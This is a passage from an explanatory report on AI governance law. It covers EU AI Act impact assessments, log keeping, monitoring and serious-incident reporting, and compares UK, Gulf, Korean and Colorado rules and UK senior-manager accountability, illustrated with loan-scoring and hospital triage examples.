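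The plan still has a gap, because no one reviews the loans the tool approves. An applicant who receives a loan they cannot afford may suffer more than one who is wrongly refused. The bank could have the officers check a sample of approvals as well.

For complaints, the bank can build on consumer credit law. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, applicants can ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can obtain an explanation, give their view and request a review. The bank's assessment should name the team that will handle these requests and include its response time.

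Article 27 sets no limit on the risk that the bank may accept. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the bank only has to describe the risks and what it will do if they occur. A bank could record that 180 more recent arrivals would receive wrong scores, change nothing and still have completed the assessment. Discrimination law and the GDPR might then stop it from using the tool.

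### Notifying the authority and using the template

After completing the assessment, the bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the filled-out template, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. For a bank's credit scoring, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The Act does not set a number of days for notifying the authority or require the bank to wait for approval. Deployers may be exempt from notifying if an authority has, for exceptional reasons such as public security, allowed the system into use before its conformity assessment.

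The template is still a draft. The AI Office published it on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It follows the six elements and comes with a draft explanatory notice on who must complete an assessment and when. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will make it easier to fill in.

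Several unofficial guides are available in the meantime. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities and divides the work into five phases. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, by the Catalan data protection officers' network DPD en xarxa, combines the fundamental rights and data protection assessments in one 64-page document. A bank that starts with either should arrange its answers under the six elements so that it can transfer them to the official template later.

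FRA has called for clear and consistent guidance on these assessments. The draft template helps with consistency, but a form alone will not show a bank how to detect that its tool works less well for recent arrivals.

### Reusing a data protection impact assessment

The bank in Lille also has to complete a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. Both assessments cover the purpose of the system, the risks to applicants and the safeguards.

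Before the 2026 amendment, Article 27(4) of the AI Act provided that where a data protection assessment already met some of the requirements, the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" it. The amended wording lets the deployer cross-refer to the data protection assessment or copy its relevant parts. The AI Office must include this option in the template where relevant.

The change simplifies the paperwork but keeps all six elements. Under the old wording, a bank could have treated the second assessment as a supplement covering only what the first had missed. It now has a clearer basis for writing a single complete document that borrows from the first assessment. A bank that uses cross-references would be sensible to attach the pages it cites, because the financial supervisor may not have a copy of the data protection assessment.

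The bank could reuse its description of the scoring process and much of its analysis of discrimination. It would probably have to add the effects on applicants' dependants, whose data it might not process, and describe how the officers will oversee the tool.

The older data protection assessment is stricter in one respect. It must set out measures to address the risks, and if a high risk would remain despite them, the bank must consult the data protection authority before it starts. Article 27 has no equivalent. An organisation that treated the data protection assessment as a minor attachment could therefore overlook the only one of the two assessments that might delay its launch.

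### The UK's data protection impact assessment

UK law has no equivalent of Article 9 or Article 27 that covers AI in general, so organisations rely mostly on the assessment in Article 35 of the UK GDPR. Article 35 requires this assessment for high-risk processing, such as systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A lender in Manchester that used the same scoring tool would need an assessment, and so would the employer in Leeds that ranks job applicants with a chatbot.

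The assessment must contain at least:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures that the controller will take to address those risks

The second item has no direct counterpart in Article 27 of the AI Act. The Leeds employer has to explain why it needs a chatbot to rank applicants at all, and whether it could get the same result with less personal data, whereas a deployer under Article 27 can start by assuming that it will use the system.

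The controller must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, the views of the people affected. It must review the assessment when the risk changes. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the ICO before starting the processing. The ICO then has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the processing would break the law, and can take six more weeks in complex cases. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions but kept this assessment.

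The UK assessment covers private employers, whom Article 27 mostly leaves out. But it applies only to controllers of personal data, so a supplier that never handles applicants' data does not have to assess its product's risks.

The courts have been willing to examine these assessments closely. In the 2020 *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's data protection impact assessment for live facial recognition was deficient, partly because the force had wrongly assumed that its use of the technology complied with the right to private life. The court also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, because it had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial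 reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

That equality duty gives UK public bodies a second reason to assess bias before they use a system. The duty does not apply to the lender in Manchester, but the lender must still avoid discriminating against applicants.

### Saudi Arabia's risk management framework

The National AI Risk Management Framework from Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, applies the same method to every type of organisation, including private employers, banks and ministries. Saudi organisations' binding duty is narrower. The implementing rules of the Personal Data Protection Law require controllers to assess the impact of certain kinds of processing.

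The framework's two reported dates probably refer to different events. The document appears to date from April 2026, as Gowling WLG report. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* gives the adoption date as 14 July, the day SDAIA launched it publicly. The difference has no legal consequence, because neither date starts a binding duty.

#### Four phases and seven categories of risk

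SDAIA's announcement, as reported in Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*, describes four phases. Gowling WLG count five because they separate identifying risks from assessing them. The steps are the same:

1. **Context and scope.** The organisation describes the system, its permitted and prohibited uses, its data and how much it does without a person. It also decides which changes will trigger a new assessment.
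2. **Identification and assessment.** The organisation lists the risks by category and rates each one.
3. **Treatment.** The organisation avoids, reduces, transfers or accepts each risk. Every safeguard has an owner, a deadline and a measure of success.
4. **Monitoring and review.** The organisation watches performance and responds to incidents after launch.

After treating the risks, the organisation reassesses the remaining risk and formally decides whether to approve the system, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it. Article 27 of the EU Act does not require deployers to make this decision. An organisation that transfers a risk through insurance or a supplier contract is still responsible for managing it.

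Gowling WLG list seven categories of risk:

- bias, discrimination and harm
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- harmful use, such as fraud or spying
- human–machine interaction, including too much trust in the system
- socioeconomic and environmental effects, such as job losses
- safety and limitations, including poor reliability

The Saudi newspaper Okaz gives a different list, which separates data protection from cybersecurity and includes transparency. Gowling WLG's list is probably closer to the document, because the firm explains what each category contains. Several of Okaz's categories repeat the names of the framework's seven ethical principles, so the newspaper may have mixed up the categories with the principles.

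The category of human–machine interaction would usefully add to the European assessments. It would lead the bank in Lille to record automation bias among its officers as a separate risk, whereas under Article 27 the bank describes its officers only as a safeguard.

#### How the ratings work

The organisation rates both likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiplies them:

| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
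|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare: under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely: 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely: 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain: 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

If the bank in the loan example were in Riyadh, it would rate unequal treatment of recent arrivals as near-certain, because the provider found it in its own tests. If the bank rated the impact as high, the score would be 12.

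The scores make systems easy to compare, but they can be misleading. A catastrophic event with a 40% chance of happening each year scores 12, the same as the bank's problem, and does not reach the highest level. A rare but catastrophic data leak scores 4, the same as a trivial fault that happens all the time. The framework defines risk partly by the uncertainty of the model's behaviour, but the formula has no separate term for uncertainty. An organisation that knew little about a new system could allow for this by choosing a higher likelihood.

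The framework's appendix gives the example of a government agency that uses a language model to help staff draft internal reports. A person reviews every output, and staff may use only non-sensitive information. The appendix identifies eight risks and rates them all as medium. This is demanding for a drafting tool, and a small firm might not have the staff to track eight risks for every such product. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches national AI risk framework* suggests that a single method could make AI systems easier to compare across sectors. That would require organisations to interpret words such as "high" in the same way.

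### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, while the EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply. It regulates "high-impact AI", which includes systems used for loan screening and recruitment. A business must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If the AI is high-impact, the business must adopt and carry out a risk management plan, arrange human supervision, plan how to explain the results and keep documents that show what it did.

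The Korean Act is weaker on fundamental rights. Businesses must only make an effort to assess the impact on people's rights before offering a high-impact product or service. They do have a commercial incentive, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. The duties fall on AI developers and on businesses that offer products or services using AI. An employer that only buys a tool to rank its own job applicants may count as a user instead, and would then not have these duties.

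Colorado's 2024 AI law would have set a stronger rule than the EU's. Most organisations that used high-risk AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, including private employers, would have had to run a risk management programme. They would also have had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

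The new Colorado law drops the risk management programme and the impact assessment. It mainly requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable results, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. An employer in Denver that uses an automated hiring tool will therefore have to respond when a rejected applicant objects, but the law will not require it to check the tool for bias before using it.

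## Keeping records, monitoring the system and reporting incidents

An assessment made before launch relies on the provider's tests and the deploying organisation's estimates, and either can turn out to be wrong once the system is used with real patients or job applicants. A system that works well at first can also get worse, for example when a software update changes the data it receives. The EU AI Act therefore requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs, tell people about the system, monitor it and report when it goes wrong. Providers must collect performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents to the authorities.

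### Logs and public registration

Logs are the records that a high-risk system generates automatically while it runs. Under Article 26(6), as published by the European Commission, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the logs instead, and Article 19 sets the same minimum. The deployer should then secure access to the logs in its contract, because it will need them to monitor the system.

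Six months is a short time to keep logs compared with the time people often have to bring a legal claim. A patient might sue a hospital two years after a mistake, when the logs no longer exist. But data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. A sensible retention period would reflect how long someone can challenge the decision, and the organisation should write down its reasons for choosing that period.

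The logs may also contain little information about what people did. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified each match. An employer that wants to prove a recruiter reviewed a ranking will probably have to record the review separately.

Police forces that use AI to identify people from recordings have heavier duties. They must document each use in the police file and send annual reports to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, leaving out sensitive operational data.

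Before a public authority uses a system on the Annex III list, Article 49 also requires it to register itself and its use of the system in an EU database. The entry includes a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment and, where there is one, of the data protection impact assessment. Anyone can read most of these entries, but those on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Only providers register systems for critical infrastructure, and they do so at national level.

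If the provider has not registered the system, Article 26(8) forbids a public body from using it and requires the body to tell the provider or distributor. A private company does not have to register its use unless it acts on a public authority's behalf. A private hospital could therefore have to assess how a triage tool affects fundamental rights, but not have to publish even a summary of the assessment.

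### Telling workers and the people affected

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It covers workers who will be "subject to" the system, such as warehouse staff whose shifts an AI system allocates. Nurses who use a triage tool are not obviously subject to it, because it assesses patients. That could change if the hospital used the tool's logs to track how often each nurse disagreed with it.

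Under Article 26(11), deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, such as job applicants or patients, must tell those people that they are using it. The duty applies even if a person makes the final decision. Police use follows separate data protection rules.

Article 26(11) does not specify when or how to tell people. A hospital could put a sentence on its registration form, but an unconscious patient would not see it. The notice also does not have to explain how the system works. Someone who wants to know what part it played in a decision must rely on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them.

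### What the deployer must watch for and when it must act

Article 26(5) sets out what deployers must do as a problem becomes more serious:

1. Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use.
2. Where relevant, pass information to the provider for its post-market monitoring.
3. If there is reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.
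4. On identifying a serious incident, immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities.

Vague instructions, like those in the Lyon example, would weaken the first step. Article 26(5) also does not set a frequency for checks or require the deployer to compare the system's outputs with what happened later. Without that comparison, a hospital cannot tell whether its triage tool is missing urgent patients.

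The third step relies on a definition of risk from EU product safety law. A product presents a risk if it could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose or in normal use. The definition does not specify an error rate. Article 26(5) refers to use "in accordance with the instructions", so the suspension duty does not literally cover a deployer that caused the problem by ignoring the instructions. That deployer would already be in breach of Article 26(1) and would have to correct its own use.

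Deployers must act under the third step before anyone has been hurt, because the step applies as soon as the system "may" create a risk. The Act does not specify when a deployer can resume use, or whether it needs the provider's or the authority's agreement to do so.

A deployer that cannot reach the provider after a serious incident has to follow Article 73 itself, with the necessary adaptations. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours and treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. A hospital could therefore take on the provider's reporting duties after a day without a reply, even though it knows much less about how the software works.

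Article 26(12) also requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities. Since the 2026 amendment, equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights have had to ask the market surveillance authority for documents created under the Act, and that authority must request them from the deployer where necessary. An employer could therefore have to produce its monitoring records after a discrimination complaint without ever dealing with the equality body directly.

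The amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 but sets no date for them.

### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring throughout the system's lifetime and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider can see patterns that a single deployer cannot. For example, one hospital might dismiss three unexplained errors, while the provider could find the same error in 40 hospitals.

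The provider must base its monitoring on a plan, which forms part of its technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a detailed template for this plan. The amendment instead requires it to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Union explained in the preamble that this would let providers adapt the plan to their own organisation. However, a deployer that uses tools from five providers may have to supply data in five formats. Providers of listed systems will also have only three months between the guidance and the start of the high-risk rules.

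For AI in machinery, the Commission must write the content of Articles 72 and 73 into the Machinery Regulation. The instructions to the Commission do not mention Article 26, so a factory that uses the machinery may not have the same monitoring duties as other deployers.

### The provider's deadlines for serious incidents

The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. It must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. activeMind.legal's *Article 73* gives the general limit as 15 days after the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Article 73 sets shorter limits for some events:

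| Type of incident | Latest date for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of people's rights across several member states | 2 days after awareness |

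The words "where applicable" are ambiguous. They could mean that the provider's reporting period starts when the hospital learns of a death, even if the hospital has not yet told the provider. Or they could refer only to cases where the hospital reports in the provider's place. A provider can protect itself by requiring its customers to report incidents to it quickly.

The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the details later. It must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In Freshfields' account of the draft guidance, the forbidden changes include modifying log files, sensor data or decision-making algorithms. A provider that quickly released a corrected version could therefore destroy evidence. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

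#### The draft guidance on serious incidents

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tries to clarify these terms. It describes reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns.

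That purpose supports a broad reading of causation, and an indirect link is enough under the draft guidance. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of a system that wrongly analyses medical data, leading a doctor to make a decision that harms a patient. The provider could not avoid reporting the incident because the doctor made the final choice. This matters because most high-risk systems will have an overseer who could, in theory, have caught the error.

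The guidance still appears to be a draft. The European Commission published it with a reporting template on 26 September 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 August, and took comments until 7 November. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendment. Deployers can plan around the 24-hour periods but should not treat them as settled law.

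#### When reporting starts and who receives the reports

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 postponement did not cover them. But they bind providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives incident reporting the same start dates as the other high-risk rules.

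Under the EU AI Act, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models have a separate reporting duty. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

Some reports on high-risk systems will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. These are mainly reports on systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for regulated products and some sensitive uses. For example, if an Irish company sells a recruitment chatbot built on its own model and the chatbot discriminates against applicants in Spain, the company reports to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the Irish authority. The amendment does not expressly require the AI Office to tell the Spanish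 authority, so that authority might find out soonest from the Spanish employer's notice under Article 26(5).

### Why banks can rely on financial rules

If EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution meets the monitoring obligation in Article 26(5) by complying with those governance rules. It also keeps its AI logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

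According to the Act's preamble, the reason is to avoid overlaps. A bank must already have internal controls and risk-management procedures, which its financial supervisor checks. A second monitoring system for the same credit-scoring tool would add work and might produce conflicting instructions.

However, the two sets of rules protect somewhat different people. Financial governance rules are mainly meant to keep the bank sound. The bank in Lille could lend profitably while its tool wrongly gave low scores to recent arrivals, and a report on loan losses would not show the applicants the bank had turned away. Its financial controls would also need to cover error rates for different groups.

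The rule also depends on who the deployer is, whatever the system does. Its wording therefore covers a bank's recruitment tool, which financial governance rules are unlikely to have been written to monitor. The rule refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so the safer reading is that Article 26(5) still requires a bank to suspend a risky system and report a serious incident.

### Example: a triage tool starts missing urgent patients

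Suppose a public hospital in Porto buys a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The provider first sold it in September 2028, after all the high-risk rules had started to apply. The hospital sees about 600 urgent patients a month. According to the instructions for use, the tool ranks 3% of urgent patients too low, or about 18 a month. The dates below assume that the tool is not legally a medical device.

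| Date | What happens | What the Act requires | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2028 | The hospital starts using the tool | Register the use beforehand, tell patients and keep logs | How to tell patients |
| 1 November | A check finds 18 missed patients in October (3%) | Continue monitoring | How often to check |
| 1 December | A check finds 30 missed patients in November (5%) | Inform the provider "where relevant" | The error rate at which this becomes relevant |
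| 8 December | The tool has missed 14 of 140 urgent patients in a week (10%), mostly older people with infections | Suspend the tool and inform the provider and the authority if there is reason to see a risk | The error rate that gives such a reason |
| 11 December | The hospital is still using the tool; a patient it ranked as non-urgent dies in the waiting room | Inform the provider immediately once the hospital identifies a serious incident | How much investigation the hospital can do first |
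| 12 December | The hospital finds that the low ranking delayed treatment, and emails the provider | Inform the distributor and the authority too | The meaning of "immediately"; 24 hours in the draft guidance |
| 13 December | The provider has not answered | Take over the provider's duty to report | When a provider counts as unreachable; 24 hours in the draft guidance |
| 22 December | Ten days have passed since the hospital found the link | Report the death by this date at the latest | Whether the ten days began with the death, which would make the deadline 21 December |

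The hospital had good grounds to contact the provider on 1 December. If the true error rate were still 3%, chance alone would produce 30 or more missed patients in fewer than one month in 100. By 8 December the rate had more than tripled and the errors were concentrated in one group of patients. Continuing to use the tool after that would have been hard to justify, although the Act sets no numerical threshold for stopping.

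Suspending the tool also has risks. If the emergency department has reduced its staff because of the tool, patients may wait longer when nurses go back to ranking everyone themselves. Article 26(5) makes no exception for cases where suspension is the more dangerous choice. The hospital should therefore plan how to work without the tool before introducing it. It should also keep enough nurses in practice at ranking patients.

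The hospital can also set its own limits. It might contact the provider after 27 missed patients in a month and suspend the tool after 36, which is twice the expected number. Weekly checks would help, because with the monthly checks in this example the hospital noticed the problem only after the error rate had been high for some time. The hospital would also need to save the tool's original ranking whenever a nurse overrode it, because the nurses' corrections would otherwise hide the decline in the tool's performance.

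The Act would allow the hospital to delete its 11 December logs after six months, in June 2029, but the hospital should keep them longer because the authority and the patient's family may both need them.

Many triage tools will be medical devices. For these, Article 73 limits the provider's reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, and the provider reports deaths and injuries under medical device law. The hospital's duties under Article 26(5) stay the same, so its staff may have to give the AI authority details of a death that the provider is reporting to a medical device regulator.

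### Records and incident reports in the United Kingdom

The closest UK equivalent of the EU's public register is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes the template's two tiers, a plain-language summary for the public and more detailed information for experts. The government first published the standard in November 2021, the year after an algorithm that estimated exam grades unfairly benefited pupils at private schools.

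The standard became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public agencies that work at some distance from ministers, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Government departments had published 125 records by April 2026, the latest available count, with more in progress. The government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool it had identified in departments as of March that year. The target did not cover the departments' arm's-length bodies, so the count is weak evidence of how completely those bodies have complied.

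The duty to publish records comes from government policy, not statute, and does not extend to private companies. Local councils and hospital trusts can publish records voluntarily. Even for departments, a record is a description of what a tool does, not a means of notifying a regulator that the tool has failed.

Incident reporting depends on the sector and on the kind of harm:

| Area | Who reports | What triggers a report |
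|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The controller, to the ICO | A personal data breach, within 72 hours where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer, to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | A serious incident involving the device |
| Financial services | The firm, to the Financial Conduct Authority | Anything of which the regulator would reasonably expect notice |
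| Safety at work | The employer, to the Health and Safety Executive or another enforcing authority | Work-related deaths and certain injuries |

These duties apply whether or not AI was involved. For medical devices in Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 set deadlines close to those in Article 73, including 10 days for a death. If the Porto tool were a medical device in a Manchester hospital, its manufacturer would have to report the death about as quickly, and the hospital would also have to report it through the health service's patient safety system.

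Bias is more likely to go unreported. Suppose the Leeds employer finds that its chatbot has been ranking women too low. An unfair ranking is not in itself a personal data breach, which is a failure of security such as a leak or unauthorised access. The other rules in the table do not require the employer to report it either, unless it is a financial firm. In the EU, the same bias could count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

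### Reporting and monitoring in the Gulf

The Gulf's data protection laws require organisations to report personal data breaches, and these duties cover AI systems like all other software. In Saudi Arabia, a controller must notify the data and AI authority, SDAIA, within 72 hours of learning of a breach that could harm people or their data. The UAE's federal law requires controllers to notify the UAE Data Office immediately, but leaves the detailed procedure to implementing regulations. Among the country's financial zones, the DIFC requires notice as soon as practicable, and the ADGM requires it within 72 hours where feasible. Qatar's 2016 law requires organisations to notify the authority and the individual if a breach could cause serious damage.

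These rules would normally cover a leak from a recruitment tool's database but, as in the UK, not a tool that ranked applicants unfairly without losing or exposing any data.

The DIFC also requires notices similar to the EU's. Organisations must notify people when they first use or access an autonomous system that processes their personal data. This duty does not cover reporting failures to the regulator.

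Most of the Gulf's AI-specific documents, including Saudi Arabia's AI risk framework and the guidelines from Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency, only advise organisations to monitor their systems. However, the AI guideline from Qatar's central bank is binding on banks there.

Sector rules can fill part of the gap, as they do in the UK. If the triage tool were a medical device in a Riyadh hospital, its manufacturer would have to report the death to the Saudi Food and Drug Authority. The UAE may add duties for federal bodies when its Cabinet issues the rules under the December 2026 law on government AI.

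## Rules that name an accountable person

The duties to oversee, assess and monitor AI mostly fall on organisations, and an organisation could meet many of them without any director knowing the system exists. The EU AI Act does not specify which senior post at a deployer must take charge. Some narrower rules identify a senior person or group. The most developed are in UK finance, where regulators approve individual managers and can act against them personally.

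### Senior managers in UK financial firms

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes individuals in UK financial firms answer for the parts of the business they run. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to establish which executives were responsible for banks' failures. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other authorised firms since 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

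A person needs a regulator's approval before taking up a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The firm must submit a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, which the regulator can consult when something goes wrong. Under the certification part of the regime, the firm itself must certify that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their work.

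Approval gives senior managers no special legal powers over AI. They can stop a system or pay for more reviewers only because their job lets them. But the regime gives them a personal reason to use that authority. To hold a manager responsible for a firm's breach, the regulator must show that:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible at the time for the activities in which the breach occurred.
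3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime started.

Suppose the lender in Manchester uses its scoring tool to approve loans automatically, and the tool approves many that borrowers cannot afford. The lender has probably broken the FCA's rules on checking affordability. A director who asked for monthly default figures and limited the tool's use when they rose would have a good answer to the third point, unlike one who relied on the supplier's brochure.

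Senior managers may delegate, but they must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee that person's work. An AI agent is not a person, so a manager could not sensibly describe giving it a task as delegation. The manager would still need someone to watch the agent.

#### Which manager answers for AI

The regime has no senior management function for AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators have rejected creating one, and attention is likely to fall on the chief operations function (SMF24), whose holder runs a firm's internal operations and technology. The PRA has already applied the regime to a technology failure, when it fined TSB's former chief information officer in 2023 over the bank's move to a new IT system.

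A good argument against a separate AI function is that if the head of lending chooses to approve loans automatically, an AI manager in another department may be unable to reverse that choice, and the head of lending might feel less responsible for it. But relying on SMF24 has a similar weakness, because the person who keeps the software running seldom decides how much bad lending is acceptable. Many smaller firms do not need an SMF24. If the Manchester lender is one of them, its chief executive or another director is likely to be responsible.

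#### What Parliament and the FCA said in 2026

The House of Commons Treasury Committee examined whether this arrangement works for AI. David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance, was a witness on 15 October 2025 (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He held that individuals in firms would answer for harm that AI caused to consumers. The trade association Innovate Finance was less comfortable, because managers find it hard to assess the risks of systems whose results nobody can fully explain.

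The Treasury Committee reported on 20 January 2026 that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks. It gave the FCA until the end of the year to publish practical guidance. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the guidance was to explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what "level of assurance" the FCA expects from senior managers for harm caused through AI.

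The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the committee's criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026). They replied that existing rules already apply to AI. The FCA pointed to a 2024 update explaining how the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to pursue good outcomes for retail customers, cover firms' use of AI. In June 2026 the FCA repeated that it would not introduce new AI regulations.

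The law is clear that a senior manager can be responsible for an AI failure. But managers also need to know how much testing is enough, and the regulators' reply did not settle that.

The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services*, on 19 October 2026. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, meetings with industry and AI testing schemes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability as one of the guidance's three subjects. The analysis recommends that firms compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

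The FCA therefore met the committee's deadline, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Investment Week reported his criticism in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), under a headline about a gap in senior managers' accountability. Examples are easier to follow than general principles, but a manager whose system resembles none of the examples still has to guess what the FCA expects.

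On 24 November the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for the firm's obligations when using AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). It also warned that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". That boundary matters because the regime covers only firms that need the regulators' permission to operate, so a technology company whose chatbot gives general help with budgeting may have no senior manager for the FCA to question.

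The FCA is due to review where the boundary lies. This is one result of the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA launched in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts that the senior managers regime will stay unchanged, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

### The senior manager for model risk

Some UK banks already have a more specific rule. In supervisory statement SS1/23, the PRA expects each of them to make a senior manager responsible for its whole approach to model risk, the danger of loss or bad decisions when a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The statement defines a model broadly as a quantitative method that turns input data into output, which clearly includes a machine-learning tool for scoring loans.

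The Bank of England's *SS1/23* groups the PRA's expectations under five principles: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk. The responsible manager has to put these principles into practice, which includes assigning roles, funding validation and correcting problems. The staff who build and use a model remain responsible for doing so properly. For example, a loan officer might oversee a scoring tool day to day, while the senior manager is accountable for whether the bank knew it had the tool and had tested it independently.

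The Bank of England's *PS6/23* records that the PRA first proposed to assign responsibility for model risk management to a single senior manager. Some banks objected that the draft seemed to make one person responsible for both running and checking models. The final version allows more than one manager to share the role. According to Deloitte's *From principle to practice*, these managers can delegate some of the work but stay accountable for all of it, and must attest every year to the bank's compliance with the principles. The annual attestation forces managers to ask questions before anything has failed, which the general regime does less directly.

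Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management* explains that SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024 to UK banks, building societies and some investment firms, but only if they have, or are seeking, approval to use internal models. Banks use these models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and mostly larger banks have them. Other firms may follow the principles voluntarily. A supervisory statement sets out expectations and is not itself a rule, although Forvis Mazars describes compliance as required. A bank that ignored the statement would still face questions from its supervisor.

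Covered banks also have to decide what counts as a model. An AI agent that moves customers' money between accounts may combine several models with ordinary software and access to payment systems. Validating each model separately could miss a failure that appears only when the parts work together.

### The data protection officer as the older pattern

Data protection law has required some organisations to appoint a named officer for much longer. Germany required many companies to do so from the late 1970s, and the GDPR applied a similar requirement across the European Union in 2018. UK law has kept the role.

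An organisation must appoint a data protection officer if it is a public authority or if its core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data about them. The Porto hospital clearly needs one, but the Leeds employer that ranks job applicants with a chatbot may not, because recruitment is probably not its core activity.

The officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance, advises on data protection impact assessments and is the regulator's contact. The organisation must provide resources and involve the officer early. It may not instruct the officer on how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

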